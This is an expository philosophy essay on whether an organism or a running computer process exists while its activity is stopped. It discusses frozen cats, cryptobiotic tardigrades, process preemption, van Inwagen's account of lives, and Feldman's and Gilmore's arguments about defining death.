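# Frozen organisms and halted computations: does a thing exist while its life, or its running, is stopped?

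## Organisms and programs that stop and start again

In metaphysics, a thing persists when it exists at more than one time. The problem of persistence is to say what makes a thing that exists now the same thing as one that existed earlier. Ordinary cases are usually easy, since a cat that falls asleep in the evening and wakes up in the morning is one cat. The problem is harder when whatever usually keeps a thing going stops completely and later starts again. This happens to some small animals when they dry out or freeze, and it often happens to computer programs.

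In an imaginary case, a healthy cat is walking around a laboratory at t1. Somebody then freezes it so quickly and carefully that its cells stay whole, and at t2 it lies in the freezer with no heartbeat, no breathing and no chemistry that serves to maintain it. At t3 technicians thaw it and a cat walks off. The second case is real and ordinary. At t1 a program is adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. By t2 the computer has switched its processor to a music player, and the adding has stopped. At t3 the adding program has the processor back, continues from where it stopped and arrives at 5,050.

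In each case, does one thing exist at t1, t2 and t3? The question has two parts, which can have different answers. Somebody might be sure that the cat at t3 is the cat from t1 and still doubt that there was any cat at t2.

### The same cat and a perfect copy

The word "same" is ambiguous here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Persistence in Time* defines numerical identity as the relation that each thing bears to itself and to nothing else, and qualitative identity as perfect similarity. Two new coins from one mint may match in every respect anyone could check and still be two coins, while a kitten and the old cat it grows into are one animal despite looking very different. The freezer puzzle is about numerical identity, so a close look at the thawed cat will not solve it, because a perfect duplicate would also have the cat's stripes, scar and dislike of the vet.

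A kind's persistence conditions are what it takes for a thing of that kind to be the very same thing at two times, and they differ from kind to kind. For example, a cat survives the loss of a hair, but a particular collection of hairs does not. On David Lewis's influential definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, a thing persists if it exists at various times, and those times need not be next to each other. The philosopher Cody Gilmore prefers "being present at" a time to "existing at" it. In *When do things die?*, Gilmore explains that, roughly, a thing is present at a time if part of its career occurs then. So asking whether the cat exists at t2 means asking whether the hours in the freezer are part of the cat's career.

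A thing is also different from an event that happens to it. A football match is an event with a first half and a second half, while the players are things. At any moment of the match the whole player seems to be there, but only part of the match is. A person's life, in one ordinary sense of the word, is also an event, and the Encyclopedia lists it as one. In the cat, this event is the breathing, digesting and repairing that goes on in its matter. Freezing plainly affects that event. Whether it also affects the cat depends on how closely the cat's existence depends on the event. A thing's existence doesn't depend at all on most events that happen to it, so players still exist when rain stops a match.

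### Locke on oaks, horses and watches

John Locke thought that a living thing's existence depends very closely on its life. In the chapter on identity that he added to *An essay concerning human understanding* in 1694, he starts with lumps of matter. A mass of atoms remains the same mass exactly as long as it consists of the same atoms, however they are arranged. But an oak that grows from a seedling into a great tree and then has its branches cut off is still the same oak, and a colt that grows into a horse, "sometimes fat, sometimes lean", is the same horse throughout. So the identity of a living thing cannot be the identity of its matter.

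Locke proposes that a living thing's identity over time lies in its life. An oak differs from a mere mass of matter because its parts are organized to take in and distribute nourishment, and so maintain its wood, bark and leaves. It remains the same plant as long as it shares in the same life, even as particles enter and leave. Likewise, the same animal is "the same continued life communicated to different particles of matter". This criterion handles growth, ageing and the replacement of every atom in the body, which is most of what we want from it. But the word "continued" makes it awkward to apply to an organism whose life stops and starts again.

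Locke does not discuss a stopped animal in setting out this view, but he comes close when he compares an animal with a watch. Both are organizations of parts fitted to an end. In an animal, he writes, the fitness of the parts and the motion "wherein life consists" begin together, and the motion comes from within. In a machine, the force comes from outside and is often absent while the parts are in perfect order. The cat in the freezer is an animal whose parts are in order but whose motion has stopped, a condition Locke associates with watches.

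It is unclear what Locke should say about the frozen cat, because his text supports two answers. In the passage on oaks he identifies a plant's individual life with its organization, which careful freezing would preserve. On that reading the cat still has its life at t2 and is the same cat throughout. In the passage on watches, however, life consists in motion, which freezing stops. On that reading the cat's continued life breaks off, and the cat seems to go out of existence with it. The thawed animal at t3 would then have to be a new one, since Locke also holds that "one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence".

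Three centuries later, Peter van Inwagen tied organisms to their lives even more strictly. *Can Life Be a Criterion of Persistence Through Time?* (Conni 2004) reports his view that things compose something larger only when their activity constitutes a life, and that an organism lasts as long as its life does.

### Animals that dry up and come back

Locke had little reason to worry about stopped animals in 1694, but there was better reason after Antonie van Leeuwenhoek described some in a letter of February 1702 (van Leeuwenhoek, *Alle de brieven. Deel 14*, 1996). Van Leeuwenhoek, a Delft cloth merchant who made his own microscopes, had found red rainwater standing in the lead gutter in front of his house. After the water dried up in the September heat, he kept some of the dry dirt in his study overnight, put it in a glass tube and poured rainwater on it, not expecting to find anything alive.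 About an hour later he saw at least a hundred small animals crawling and swimming. They were rotifers, which have two wheel-like organs at the head end.

He repeated the trial the next day with boiled and cooled rainwater, so the animals could hardly have come from the water, and again found about a hundred within half an hour. The following February he wetted dirt that had lain on paper for more than five months. One animal was swimming after half an hour, and several more after three hours.

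According to Nautilus' *The Animals That Exist Between Life and Death* (2025), van Leeuwenhoek never hinted at whether he thought the animals had come back from the dead or stayed alive. His letter suggests otherwise. He argued that their skins, like the shells of caterpillar eggs, must keep the moisture in, and that without such skins they would inevitably die in dry weather. This argument only makes sense if he thought they had stayed moist and alive.

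In the 1770s the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani dried and revived rotifers and tardigrades, which are tiny eight-legged animals, up to sixteen times. He wrote that they came back from a state which "if it was not death, certainly cannot be called life" (reprinted in *Mechanisms of Desiccation Tolerance*). Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck proposed in 1801 that the movement that constitutes life can stop for a time without the individual dying, as long as its organs remain able to work again.

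*La controverse Doyère-Pouchet sur la reviviscence animale* (Sukiennicka, 2020) describes a dispute over reviving dried animals that peaked in Paris in 1859. Louis Doyère had dried tardigrades under vacuum, using sulphuric acid and calcium chloride to draw off the water, and had heated them to as much as 120 degrees Celsius. They could still revive if he moistened them very slowly. He concluded that a properly dried animal has no vital activity and keeps life only in potential. Félix-Archimède Pouchet, a naturalist from Rouen, argued that the same laws govern all life, so dead rotifers stay dead just as dead men and molluscs do. He mocked those who believed in resurrection and suggested that either some envelope had kept the animals from drying out completely, or they had died and new animals had arisen spontaneously from the remains.

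Biologists abandoned spontaneous generation long ago, but Pouchet's second explanation still illustrates the difference between numerical and qualitative identity. If it were right, the tardigrade in the wet tube would be a new animal, however closely it resembled the one that went into the oven. Pouchet supported this explanation by noting that Doyère had not recorded how many animals he dried, and that there were often more afterwards than before.

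The two men took their dispute to the Société de biologie, which appointed a commission of seven. Its report, by the anatomist Paul Broca, appeared in March 1860. The commission treated a tardigrade as fully dry once further drying no longer reduced its weight, and found that animals dry by this test could still revive. Sukiennicka says the commission found in Doyère's favor, but Clegg (2001), in *Cryptobiosis*, says it took no firm position but leaned his way. Broca reasoned that if water alone could restore a completely dry body's functions, there would be no need for a special vital principle, and life would be nothing more than organization in action.

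The Cambridge biologist David Keilin coined the word "cryptobiosis", meaning hidden life, in a 1959 review of the subject's history. An organism in this state shows no visible signs of life, and its metabolism, in the words that Clegg quotes, "becomes hardly measurable, or comes reversibly to a standstill". Drying, cold, lack of oxygen or a high concentration of salt can cause it. Keilin distinguished cryptobiosis from dormancy, in which metabolism only slows down. Hibernation is a form of dormancy. Polytechnique Insights' *How to put life on hold… or die temporarily* also counts the lentils in a kitchen cupboard as dormant, since they can still germinate on wet cotton wool.

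Dormancy is not much of a problem for Locke, because the organism's life continues, only more slowly. Cryptobiosis is a problem if metabolism stops completely, though the "or" in Keilin's definition leaves room for cases where it does not. Clegg suspects that Keilin included "hardly measurable" because he recognized that it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to prove by experiment that there was no metabolism at all.

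The stops can be very long. Radiocarbon dating in *A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost shares adaptive mechanisms* indicates that roundworms revived from the permafrost had been in cryptobiosis for about 46,000 years. The philosophers' cat is roughly the same case, but with an animal that people care about.

### What happens when a program stops

A program on a disk is a list of instructions together with some data. Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau call it "a lifeless thing" in their textbook chapter *The Abstraction* (2019). To run it, the operating system, the software that manages the machine, loads the instructions into memory and has the processor carry them out. Computer scientists call one particular run of a program a process. Starting the same program twice creates two separate processes that are exactly alike at the start. The file on the disk obviously exists at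 t2. The puzzle is about the particular run that began before t1, which is what "the program" means in the example.

A computer usually has many more processes than processors, so it switches between processes fast enough that all of them seem to run at once. The scheduler is the part of the operating system that selects which process runs next. In preemption, the scheduler interrupts a running program and gives its hardware to another, usually with the aim of resuming the first one later. The interrupted program does not have to cooperate, and its instructions need not mention the interruption.

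To resume a halted program, the operating system needs a record of how far the program had got. The program's state at any moment includes the contents of its memory and of the registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the values in immediate use. One register indicates which instruction comes next. When the program stops, the operating system copies the registers into memory. When the program resumes, the system copies them back, and the program continues where it stopped.

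For the adding program, this is very little. If the program is interrupted just after adding 57, the saved state includes the number 57, the running total of 1,653 and the place in the instructions where it should resume. When these are restored, the next step is to add 58. Someone who inspected the memory at t2 could work out everything the program was going to do, although it is not running then.

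The Arpaci-Dusseaus define a process as a running program. Taken literally, this means that there is no process at t2, since nothing is running then. Yet the states they say a process can be in include "ready", meaning that it could run but the operating system is running something else. So they count the process as existing throughout. They offer the definition as an informal one, and it would be unfair to press it, but like Locke they waver between an organization that is fit to operate and its actual operation.

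### Four answers about t2

Whether the thing exists at t2 is a different question from whether it is alive then, since rocks exist without being alive. The first question has four possible answers, which apply to both the cat and the program.

- **The thing has ended for good.** There was a cat until the freezing, and the animal that walks away at t3 is a different cat, which began with the thaw and is exactly like the old one. Likewise the run that finishes the sum is a new run that starts from the old one's numbers.
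- **It exists but is stopped.** The cat is in the freezer, whole, with no life going on in it, much as a watch that nobody has wound is still a watch. The preempted program is there too, and is not running.
- **It is out of existence for a while.** At t2 there is no cat, only matter in the arrangement of a cat, and at t3 the original cat is back. The name for this is intermittent existence. Some people would say the same of a watch that a repairer takes to pieces and puts together again.
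- **Its activity is still going on.** The halt is only apparent. The cat's life continues at t2 in some form that does not show, and the program's computation includes the wait, as a chess game includes the time when nobody is moving a piece.

Nothing obliges anyone to give the same answer for the cat and for the program.

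## Van Inwagen in 1990: an organism lasts as long as its life

Peter van Inwagen's *Material Beings* (1990) is a book about parts and wholes, best known for the claim that there are no tables. Nolan, in *Metaphysical Language, Ordinary Language and Peter van Inwagen’s Material Beings*, calls it immensely important "even though hardly any metaphysicians accept its central conclusion". Van Inwagen discusses the frozen cat around the middle of the book, as a difficulty for one of its principles.

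Two of van Inwagen's claims bear on the cat. The first, about when some particles make up a single thing, matters for t2. The second, about when an organism at one time is the same organism as one at another time, matters for t3. The slogan that an organism lasts as long as its life covers both claims, but they need to be considered separately when an organism is frozen.

### When some things make up one thing

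Van Inwagen (1987), in *When Are Objects Parts?*, had already asked the question he tries to answer in the book. Suppose an omnipotent person has some objects, no two of which share a part. What would this person have to do to get them to compose something? Van Inwagen calls this the Special Composition Question. Some objects compose a thing if they are all parts of it, no two of them share a part, and it has no part that is wholly separate from all of them. The bricks of a brick house compose the house. So do its north and south halves, if there are such things, and so do its atoms.

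An answer would tell us when composition happens without telling us what it is. Van Inwagen compares this to the rule that a number has a reciprocal if it isn't zero, which is true but doesn't help somebody who doesn't know what a reciprocal is. Gilmore makes the same point about van Inwagen's eventual answer. It aims to state the conditions under which things compose something, as a matter of necessity. Since it isn't a definition of "compose", nobody can refute it just by pointing out that "is one thing" doesn't mean "is alive".

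Van Inwagen denies that things make up a new object whenever they touch, though that seems natural when somebody builds a model of Salisbury Cathedral out of loose wooden blocks. When two people shake hands, he says, no new object shaped like a statue of two people shaking hands comes into being and then perishes when they let go. Anybody who disagrees has to say whether the same object comes back the next time they shake hands, and whether it is also the object that appears when one of them touches the other's knee with an elbow. He admits that he can't prove there is no such object from any premise more plausible than that claim itself.

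He also rejects fastening, the relation between a nut and the bolt it is threaded on, which hold together against most pushes and pulls. These rejections matter for the frozen cat, whose particles are in contact and stick together very firmly. If contact or fastening were enough for composition, there would obviously be some large object in the freezer at t2, and the only question would be whether it was the cat. Van Inwagen can't use either relation to show that there is such an object.

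At the other extreme is universalism, the view that any objects whatever compose something, however scattered they are. *More van Inwagen* (2001), a handout on the book, lists premises from his argument against it, and the first few are hard to deny. For a particular woman, they are that she exists now and existed ten years ago, that she has always been an organism, and that at every moment she consists of some atoms or other. Many of the atoms she consisted of ten years ago have since left her, but if universalism is true, the whole set still composes something today, much of it scattered across fields, rivers and other people. Van Inwagen thinks a universalist must also hold that the same atoms can't compose one thing now and a different thing later. In that case the woman is now this scattered object, which is absurd. A universalist could reject van Inwagen's added assumption, and it isn't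 obvious why universalists should accept it. But the argument does show that van Inwagen is looking for a relation that particles can enter and leave while the whole continues to exist.

In *Material Beings*, van Inwagen answers that some things compose something if and only if their activity "constitutes a life". Skowronski, in *Cryptobiosis and Composition*, calls this answer Organicism. The things in question are ultimately what van Inwagen calls simples, which have no parts and make up all matter. If current physics is right, they are quarks, electrons and the like. (An extra clause covers a lone simple, which counts as composing itself.) When the activity of some simples constitutes a life, they compose an organism. On this view, the material world contains only organisms and simples. There are simples arranged in the shape of a table, but there is no table, and for the same reason there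 are no stones, watches or computers.

### What makes an event a life

A life in van Inwagen's sense is a particular event, so two cats that live in exactly the same way still have separate lives. He leaves it to biologists to find out what such events consist of, but he gives three marks that distinguish them from other events. A life is well-individuated, self-maintaining and jealous. Atkinson (2016) collects these marks into a definition in *A Reply to Anders’ ‘Mind, Mortality and Material Being’*.

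An event is well individuated if there is a reasonably clear answer to whether an event observed at one time is the same as one observed at another. A cat's life, for example, follows an unbroken path through space and time from the vet's in September to the sofa in June. Conni reports that van Inwagen counts flames and waves as self-maintaining events but thinks a flame is much less well individuated than a life. Suppose somebody lights a second candle from the first, holds the two flames together until they merge, and then pulls the candles apart. It is hard to believe there is a fact about which flame is now which.

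A fountain lacks the second mark, self-maintenance. Its jet keeps its shape for hours while the water in it changes, so it looks a bit like an organism, but it needs a pump. When the pump stops, the jet collapses, because nothing going on in the water can keep it up. A life needs only its own processes to keep going. Atkinson glosses this as needing no external support, which can't be quite right, since a cat needs food and air. It is better to draw the line by where the maintaining happens. The cat's own processes turn food into living tissue, whereas nothing in the jet works the pump.

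Zimmerman (1999) says in *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival* that an organism maintains itself when its simples directly cause there to be later simples organized in roughly the same way. A cat's kittens therefore do not continue its life, and neither would a clone, however similar. He calls a particularly stable weather pattern, such as a hurricane, at best a pale imitation of a life.

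Calling lives jealous means that the activity of the same simples can't constitute two lives at the same time. Waves aren't jealous, since two ripples can cross a pond in different directions, and the same water moves in both where they meet. A carbon atom in a cat's liver can still take part in both the life of a cell and the life of the cat, because the simples whose activity constitutes the cell's life are only a few of those whose activity constitutes the cat's. But a second organism can't have exactly the same simples as the cat at the same time.

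### The principle called Life

Van Inwagen's answer on composition concerns one time at a time. Conni reports that van Inwagen doubts whether any such answer can logically commit anyone to a view about persistence, so he states a separate principle, called Life. He thinks Locke's "same continued life" came close to it. But Locke treats masses of matter as things in their own right, which share their places with oaks and horses. Van Inwagen doesn't believe in these masses, and holds that where an oak stands there are only the simples and the oak.

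His careful statement of the principle compares two times, and it works as follows.

1. Take some simples whose activity constitutes a life at the earlier time, such as those in a kitten in 2010. By the answer on composition, they compose an organism.
2. Take some simples whose activity constitutes a life at the later time, such as those in an old cat in 2024. They compose an organism too. There may be no simple that belongs to both groups.
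3. Ask whether the life going on in the kitten and the life going on in the old cat are one event.
4. If they are, the kitten and the old cat are the same organism. If they aren't, they are two organisms.

This account replaces a question about organisms with a question about lives, which arguably only moves the difficulty. According to Conni, van Inwagen accepts that he still has to say as much as he can about how lives persist. The gradual replacement of simples is not a problem for him, just as it wasn't for Locke. But he thinks a life can end even when activity never stops. When an amoeba divides, he holds, the old life ends and two new ones begin. The frozen cat raises the opposite possibility, that a life might be interrupted without ending.

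Paraphrases of Life differ on whether it implies that there is no cat while the cat's life isn't going on. The principle opens with a looser sentence than the careful statement. In Conni's version of that sentence, an organism that exists at a certain moment exists "whenever and wherever" the event that is its life at that moment is going on. This guarantees a cat for as long as the life lasts, but it doesn't rule out a cat at other times, which would take the word "only". Zimmerman's paraphrase does rule this out, since it says the organism lasts "just so long as" its life continues. Conni's version is poor evidence that "only" is missing from the book, because Conni's wording of the careful statement also departs from the text that Atkinson quotes.

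The careful statement applies only when a life is going on at both times. If a life is going on at t1 but not at t2, the statement doesn't settle whether the cat is in the freezer. It does apply to t1 and t3, so somebody could accept it, hold that the cat at t3 is the cat from t1, and have no opinion about the time in between.

But whatever the exact wording of Life, van Inwagen's answer on composition implies the strict life condition, the claim that an organism exists only while its life is going on. A cat isn't a simple, so there is a cat only if some simples compose one, and they do so only if their activity constitutes a life. If no life is going on in the freezer at t2, nothing in there is a cat. Anyone who holds that the cat exists at t2 must either show that a life is going on then or change the answer on composition, and van Inwagen tries both.

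### The cat that might still be alive

Before the cat, he considers an easier case. A man's heart and breathing stop, and a doctor restarts his heart. The man who recovers is surely the man who had the heart attack. But his life may not have stopped at all, since much goes on in a body for a while without a pulse.

Van Inwagen supposes that somebody cools a healthy cat almost to absolute zero, using a technique nobody has yet that does no irreversible organic damage, and later revives it. It seems clear that the revived cat is the original cat, and also that the cat's life ceased when it was frozen. But if a life that has ceased is over, the thawed cat has a different life, and by the principle Life it is a different cat. Skowronski points out that anybody who accepts van Inwagen's answer on composition and thinks the frozen cat isn't alive has to say that the cat goes out of existence and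 comes back later, "if it is even then the same cat".

Van Inwagen's first response is to doubt that the life ceased. Breathing, digestion and the chemistry inside the cells have stopped. But in a warm cat these activities are made up of smaller ones, down to the interactions of particles, and many of those interactions continue in the frozen cat. Conni describes its atoms as still bonded to one another by complicated movements of electrons and photons, without which the cat would fall apart into atomic nuclei. Van Inwagen finds it attractive to say that the cat's life persists in these processes, much reduced. Skowronski reports that van Inwagen calls such an animal a "living corpse" and attributes the phrase to his fondness for oxymorons.

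If this is right, the cat's life continues without a gap from t1 to t3, so the same cat exists throughout and meets even the strict life condition.

Skowronski objects in a note that a frozen corpse would presumably show the same kind of small-scale processes, although it is not alive. Electrons would hold together both a cat frozen while healthy and a cat frozen a day after it died. If that is enough for a life in the first cat, it is hard to see why it isn't enough in the second.

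A defender of van Inwagen could reply that small-scale processes amount to a life only when the particles are arranged in the right way, and that a day on the kitchen floor has ruined the dead cat's arrangement. This explains how the two cats differ, but the explanation depends mostly on the arrangement, which is left over from before the freezing, and very little on anything going on at t2.

Van Inwagen's view of stones adds to the problem. The atoms in a stone also hold together through the movements of electrons, and he thinks that there are no stones, because nothing that goes on there constitutes a life. The electrons in the frozen cat keep its molecules in one piece, as they would in a stone, but they don't take anything in or repair anything, so they don't seem to maintain the cat in the way that the second mark of a life requires. Judged by the marks, the cat's small-scale activity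 looks more like what goes on in a stone than like a life.

Skowronski's objection is strongest when the animal was thoroughly dead before it froze. If a cat's heart stops and somebody freezes the body within seconds, before anything has decayed, it is much less obvious that this cat should be classed with the one from the kitchen floor.

### Suspended and disrupted lives

For readers who deny that the frozen cat is alive, Van Inwagen also offers a way to say that its life has stopped and that the thawed cat is still the original one. This depends on a distinction between two ways a life can cease.

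A life is suspended if it has ceased but the simples that were caught up in it keep their own properties and their relations to one another because nothing disturbs them. Van Inwagen's example is the cat near absolute zero. A life is disrupted if its simples have separated, as when a bomb blows the organism to bits. A life is also disrupted in an ordinary death, once the body has decayed normally at room temperature for, say, fifteen minutes.

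A suspended life can begin again if it gets the energy it needs. Van Inwagen suggests that "a gentle prod" might be enough, such as an electrical stimulus to the heart muscle of the newly thawed cat. A disrupted life can never begin again. Any life that later goes on in the same matter is a different life and so, by the principle, the life of a different organism.

Van Inwagen says that a life can have "ceased" and still be "there". Similarly, nobody is playing at half-time in a football match, but the match isn't over, and the second half belongs to the same match as the first. On this picture, a life that restarts is one event with a pause in it, since a particular event can't happen twice. Atkinson lists suspension and disruption as two "modes of death", taking death to be the cessation of life. That label is Atkinson's, not van Inwagen's, and it has the awkward result that a cat frozen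 overnight and then revived has died.

The distinction depends on whether the simples have kept the particular relations to one another that they had when the life stopped. Conni presents it as depending only on whether the atoms remain bonded, but many atoms are still bonded to their neighbors in the fragments left by a bomb and in a corpse that has decayed for a week. A corpse loses those relations by degrees, so van Inwagen's "say, fifteen minutes" can hardly be a sharp boundary. He is used to dealing with vagueness, and according to Nolan, the last two chapters of the book argue for replacing classical logic in metaphysics with a three-valued logic.

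### Why reassembly is not enough

Why can't a disrupted life start again? Suppose somebody collected every atom of the cat that the bomb destroyed and put each one back exactly where it had been. The cat that got up would match the old one in every detail and be made of the same matter.

Van Inwagen's answer is about causes, and it is clearest in his argument about the resurrection of the dead, which Zimmerman quotes. At each instant, van Inwagen says, a man's atoms are where they are because of the processes that make up his life. If a fire destroys the man completely and God later reassembles the atoms, they will be where they are because of a miracle, not because of those processes, and "the causal chain has been irrevocably broken". Van Inwagen gives a parallel case about a manuscript in Augustine's handwriting. If the original burned, no document produced later is the original, not even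 a perfect match made by God.

Zimmerman explains that van Inwagen does not count the old body's influence on the reassembled one as the kind that continues a life. The old body has some influence, since whoever reassembles it needs to know what it was like, but the old arrangement serves only as a blueprint, and its influence passes through that person's mind. For a life to continue, the later activity has to come directly from the earlier activity, within the organism.

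The frozen cat meets this condition, or nearly. At t2 each atom is where it is because the cat's living processes put it there and nothing has moved it since. When the technicians thaw the cat, they supply heat and perhaps a shock to the heart, but they don't direct any atom to its place. The corpse from the kitchen floor fails the condition, though not as badly as the cat that was blown up. Decay has moved its parts, and somebody would have to put them back to get a living cat. The cases in between are harder. Surgeons also put parts back in living patients, and nobody thinks that the patient who wakes up is a new organism. Presumably the difference is that the patient's life continues during the operation and incorporates the repair, but with a nearly intact corpse it is hard to say how much repair is too much.

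Van Inwagen holds that a disrupted life cannot start again, and he has gone to some lengths to keep this view while believing in the resurrection of the dead. Zimmerman reports that van Inwagen at one time thought God could save people only by secretly removing the corpse, or at least the brain and central nervous system, at the moment of apparent death and leaving a replica behind. The life of the person who seems to have died would then never be disrupted.

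### Adding "or results from"

The distinction between suspended and disrupted lives makes it possible for the cat at t3 to be the cat from t1. It doesn't yet put a cat in the freezer at t2, because the answer on composition still requires activity that constitutes a life. So van Inwagen widens the answer. Skowronski gives two versions of the widened form. In the long one, some things compose something if their activity constitutes a life, or if two conditions hold:

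- Their properties and their relations to one another are not changing, at least at the level at which the processes of life take place.
- When they were last changing, their activity constituted a life.

The qualification about levels is there because particles never completely stop moving, even in a cat near absolute zero. Everything on the scale of the cat's chemistry has stopped.

The short version treats keeping still as a special sort of activity, so that some things compose something if and only if their activity "constitutes or results from a life". On its own, this would let in too much, since the rotting of a corpse also results, in an everyday sense, from the life that came before. The long version excludes a rotting corpse because it is still changing, and a frozen corpse because the last thing its simples did before they stopped was decay. This response therefore distinguishes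 the two cats in the freezer, which the idea of a life in the electrons could not do. But it makes the presence of an animal in the freezer depend on what the particles were doing before they stopped, and Skowronski attacks this feature with a printed copy of the frozen cat.

Van Inwagen makes the same change to the principle Life. In Conni's version, the activity of the simples at each of the two times must constitute or result from a life, and the organisms are the same if and only if the life is the same. The principle now applies to t2, when by assumption no life is going on. The activity of the cat's simples constitutes a life at t1, and their stillness at t2 results from that same life. So the cat in the freezer is the cat from t1, and by the same reasoning it is also the cat at t3.

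The long version suits an imaginary cat better than real animals. It requires the simples to go more or less straight from living to keeping still, which a perfect freezing technique would ensure. Drying is slower. A tardigrade loses nearly all its water, and it seems likely that its metabolism has stopped, or all but stopped, while the last of the water is still leaving. If so, the last change its simples underwent was drying out, and the long version, taken literally, implies that the dry tardigrade does not exist. Van Inwagen probably did not intend this. He could loosen the wording to allow for changes that leave the life able to restart. But then whether the animal exists would depend mostly on whether its life can restart, and much less on what the simples were doing when they last changed.

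The widened principles imply that the cat exists while its life is suspended, but van Inwagen is less definite. Atkinson quotes him as writing that it is "not absolutely essential" to his position to say so, "but I feel inclined to say that it does". So he doesn't hold the strict life condition, although Zimmerman's "just so long as" suggests that he does. If the frozen cat is alive, as he would like to say, then the condition is true of the cat, but only because its life never stopped. If the cat isn't alive, he is inclined to reject the condition. Since he doesn't regard the point as essential, he could also accept that the cat doesn't exist while it is frozen. He does insist that the cat before the freezing and the cat after the thaw are the same cat.

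## Feldman in 1992: ceasing to live without dying

Van Inwagen mainly worried about whether the cat that leaves the freezer is the cat that went in. In 1992, Fred Feldman asked whether organisms in this condition have died, in his book *Confrontations with the Reaper* and his article *The enigma of death*. He holds that an organism in suspended animation, the philosophers' usual name for cryptobiosis, has stopped living but has not died. If he is right, dying is not the same as ceasing to live, and it is hard to say what else it could be.

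Feldman uses "alive" for a property that cats share with trees and bacteria, while van Inwagen uses "life" for a particular event that goes on in one organism. So Feldman asks whether the cat at t2 has this property and, if it doesn't, whether losing it was a death. He can ask this without a theory of when particles compose something.

### The standard analysis

Most people would probably say that dying is ceasing to be alive. Feldman calls this the standard analysis. More precisely, a thing dies at a moment if and only if it ceases to be alive at that moment. This is false if something can cease to be alive without dying, or can die at a moment when it doesn't cease to be alive. Frozen organisms seem to provide examples of both.

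"Dies" here has the sense it has in "Mary died at midnight". Gilmore distinguishes this from "Mary was dying at midnight", since somebody can be dying for a while, then recover and live for many more years.

Plato proposed a rival to the standard analysis, defining death as the separation of the soul from the body. In the encyclopedia entry *Death*, Feldman points out that materialists can't accept this definition because they think there are no souls. Neither can anyone who thinks plants and lower animals can die but lack souls.

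The standard analysis explains death in terms of life, so it would help to know what life is. According to Fischer's (1993) review of the book, Feldman argues that several plausible definitions of life all fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes one of his counterexamples, the Jonah Problem. Vitalists think that living things contain a special substance that makes them alive, but a dead whale with a living Jonah inside it would contain that substance too. Defining living things as those that contain DNA doesn't work either, because corpses contain DNA. Feldman concludes that life is a mystery.

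He then supposes that we understand life roughly and asks whether we can define death in terms of it. This is reasonable, but it leaves his argument somewhat exposed, because we would want a definition of life to decide whether a cat near absolute zero is alive, even though we don't need one to know that a purring cat is.

### The case against it

Feldman's argument from suspended animation is short. Here it is for a tardigrade that dries out.

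1. The tardigrade is alive before it dries out.
2. While it is dry, it is not alive, because it isn't doing the things that make an organism alive.
3. While it is dry, it is not dead either, because it can live again.
4. So when it dried out, it ceased to be alive and did not die.

The conclusion contradicts the standard analysis. Someone might object that whatever isn't alive is dead, so steps 2 and 3 can't both be true. Gilmore replies that his wallet is neither alive nor dead. "Alive" and "dead" exclude each other, as "red" and "green" do, but some things are neither. The objection is more plausible if it covers only things that were once alive, which rules out the wallet. But Gilmore thinks even this weaker rule has exceptions, some of which don't involve freezing or drying. A common one is an amoeba that has divided.

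The argument is easier to resist at step 2. In its 2026 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the capacity view of life, on which a frozen embryo is alive because it can still carry on its vital processes. The embryo then hasn't ceased to be alive, and the standard analysis survives. Feldman's argument refutes that analysis only if he is right that the stopped organism is neither alive nor dead, and his search for a better definition is for people who agree with him about this.

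### Adding "permanently" and "irreversibly"

If ceasing to be alive isn't enough for dying, perhaps a thing dies when it ceases *permanently* to be alive. This would distinguish a dry tardigrade, which may start living again, from a dead one, which has stopped for good.

Feldman rejects this definition, and so does Gilmore, with a case of his own that he calls Shattering. An organism named Alpha goes directly from active life into suspended animation and stays there until somebody drops it and it shatters. Suppose that it freezes on Monday and shatters on Friday. Alpha ceased to be alive on Monday and never lived again, so it ceased permanently on Monday. According to the definition, then, it died on Monday, when it had merely entered suspended animation.

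Suppose two tardigrades freeze in exactly the same way on Monday, and on Friday a technician thaws one and accidentally destroys the other by dropping it. The definition has the odd result that the dropped tardigrade had been dead since Monday, while the other never died. Yet on Wednesday the two were in the same condition, and differed only in what would happen to them on Friday.

Feldman also considers a stronger version, on which a thing dies when it "ceases permanently and irreversibly to be alive". This avoids the conclusion that Alpha died on Monday, since a technician could still have revived it then. But in Gilmore's case, Alpha ceased to be alive on Monday and its condition became irreversible only on Friday, so there is no moment at which it ceased both permanently and irreversibly to be alive. On this definition Alpha never dies, even though it is now in pieces.

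Gilmore credits the philosopher Jens Johansson with a possible way out. Perhaps Alpha dies over the whole stretch from Monday to Friday, not at a single moment. But then a tardigrade that lay frozen for thirty years before it shattered took thirty years to die, even though warmth and water could have revived it for nearly all of that time. It is more natural to say that it died when it shattered. If so, the standard analysis is also wrong in the other direction, because the tardigrade died at a moment when it didn't cease to be alive.

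### Physical impossibility

Feldman's next definition no longer requires a thing to stop living and become unable to live again at the same moment. On this definition, a thing dies at a certain moment if it has permanently stopped living by then and if, at that moment, it becomes physically impossible for it ever to live again. Alpha stopped living on Monday, and living again plausibly became impossible for it when it shattered on Friday. So the definition correctly implies that Alpha died on Friday.

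Gilmore suggests that something is "physically impossible" at a time if the laws of nature, together with a complete description of the world up to and including that time, rule it out. On this reading, what is physically impossible for a frozen organism depends on everything around it as well as on its own condition, and Gilmore uses this to construct a counterexample.

In Gilmore's Deep Space case, a dried tardigrade called Delta is traveling between the stars on a piece of rock. The stars around it explode as supernovas, and from a certain instant it is physically necessary that their radiation will destroy Delta before anything that could revive it arrives. At that instant the radiation hasn't reached Delta, which is as sound as it was an hour earlier. According to the definition, Delta dies then. Gilmore thinks that it dies later, when the radiation damages it. This seems right, since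 a passenger on a plane that is certain to crash hasn't died yet.

The definition faces a further problem if the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that the laws and the past together fix everything that will ever happen. In that case, if a frozen organism will never revive, its revival is already physically impossible when it is frozen. Then Alpha died on Monday after all, and "physically impossible" adds nothing to "permanently". The definition can help only if determinism is false. It would be strange if we had to settle whether determinism is true before we could say when a tardigrade died.

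David Hershenov has a different complaint about irreversibility in *The Problematic Role of “Irreversibility” in the Definition of Death*. If it turned out that the laws of biology ruled out reviving certain beings that had been frozen for centuries, they would have been dead all that time without anyone knowing. Feldman could probably accept this, since people often don't know whether something has died.

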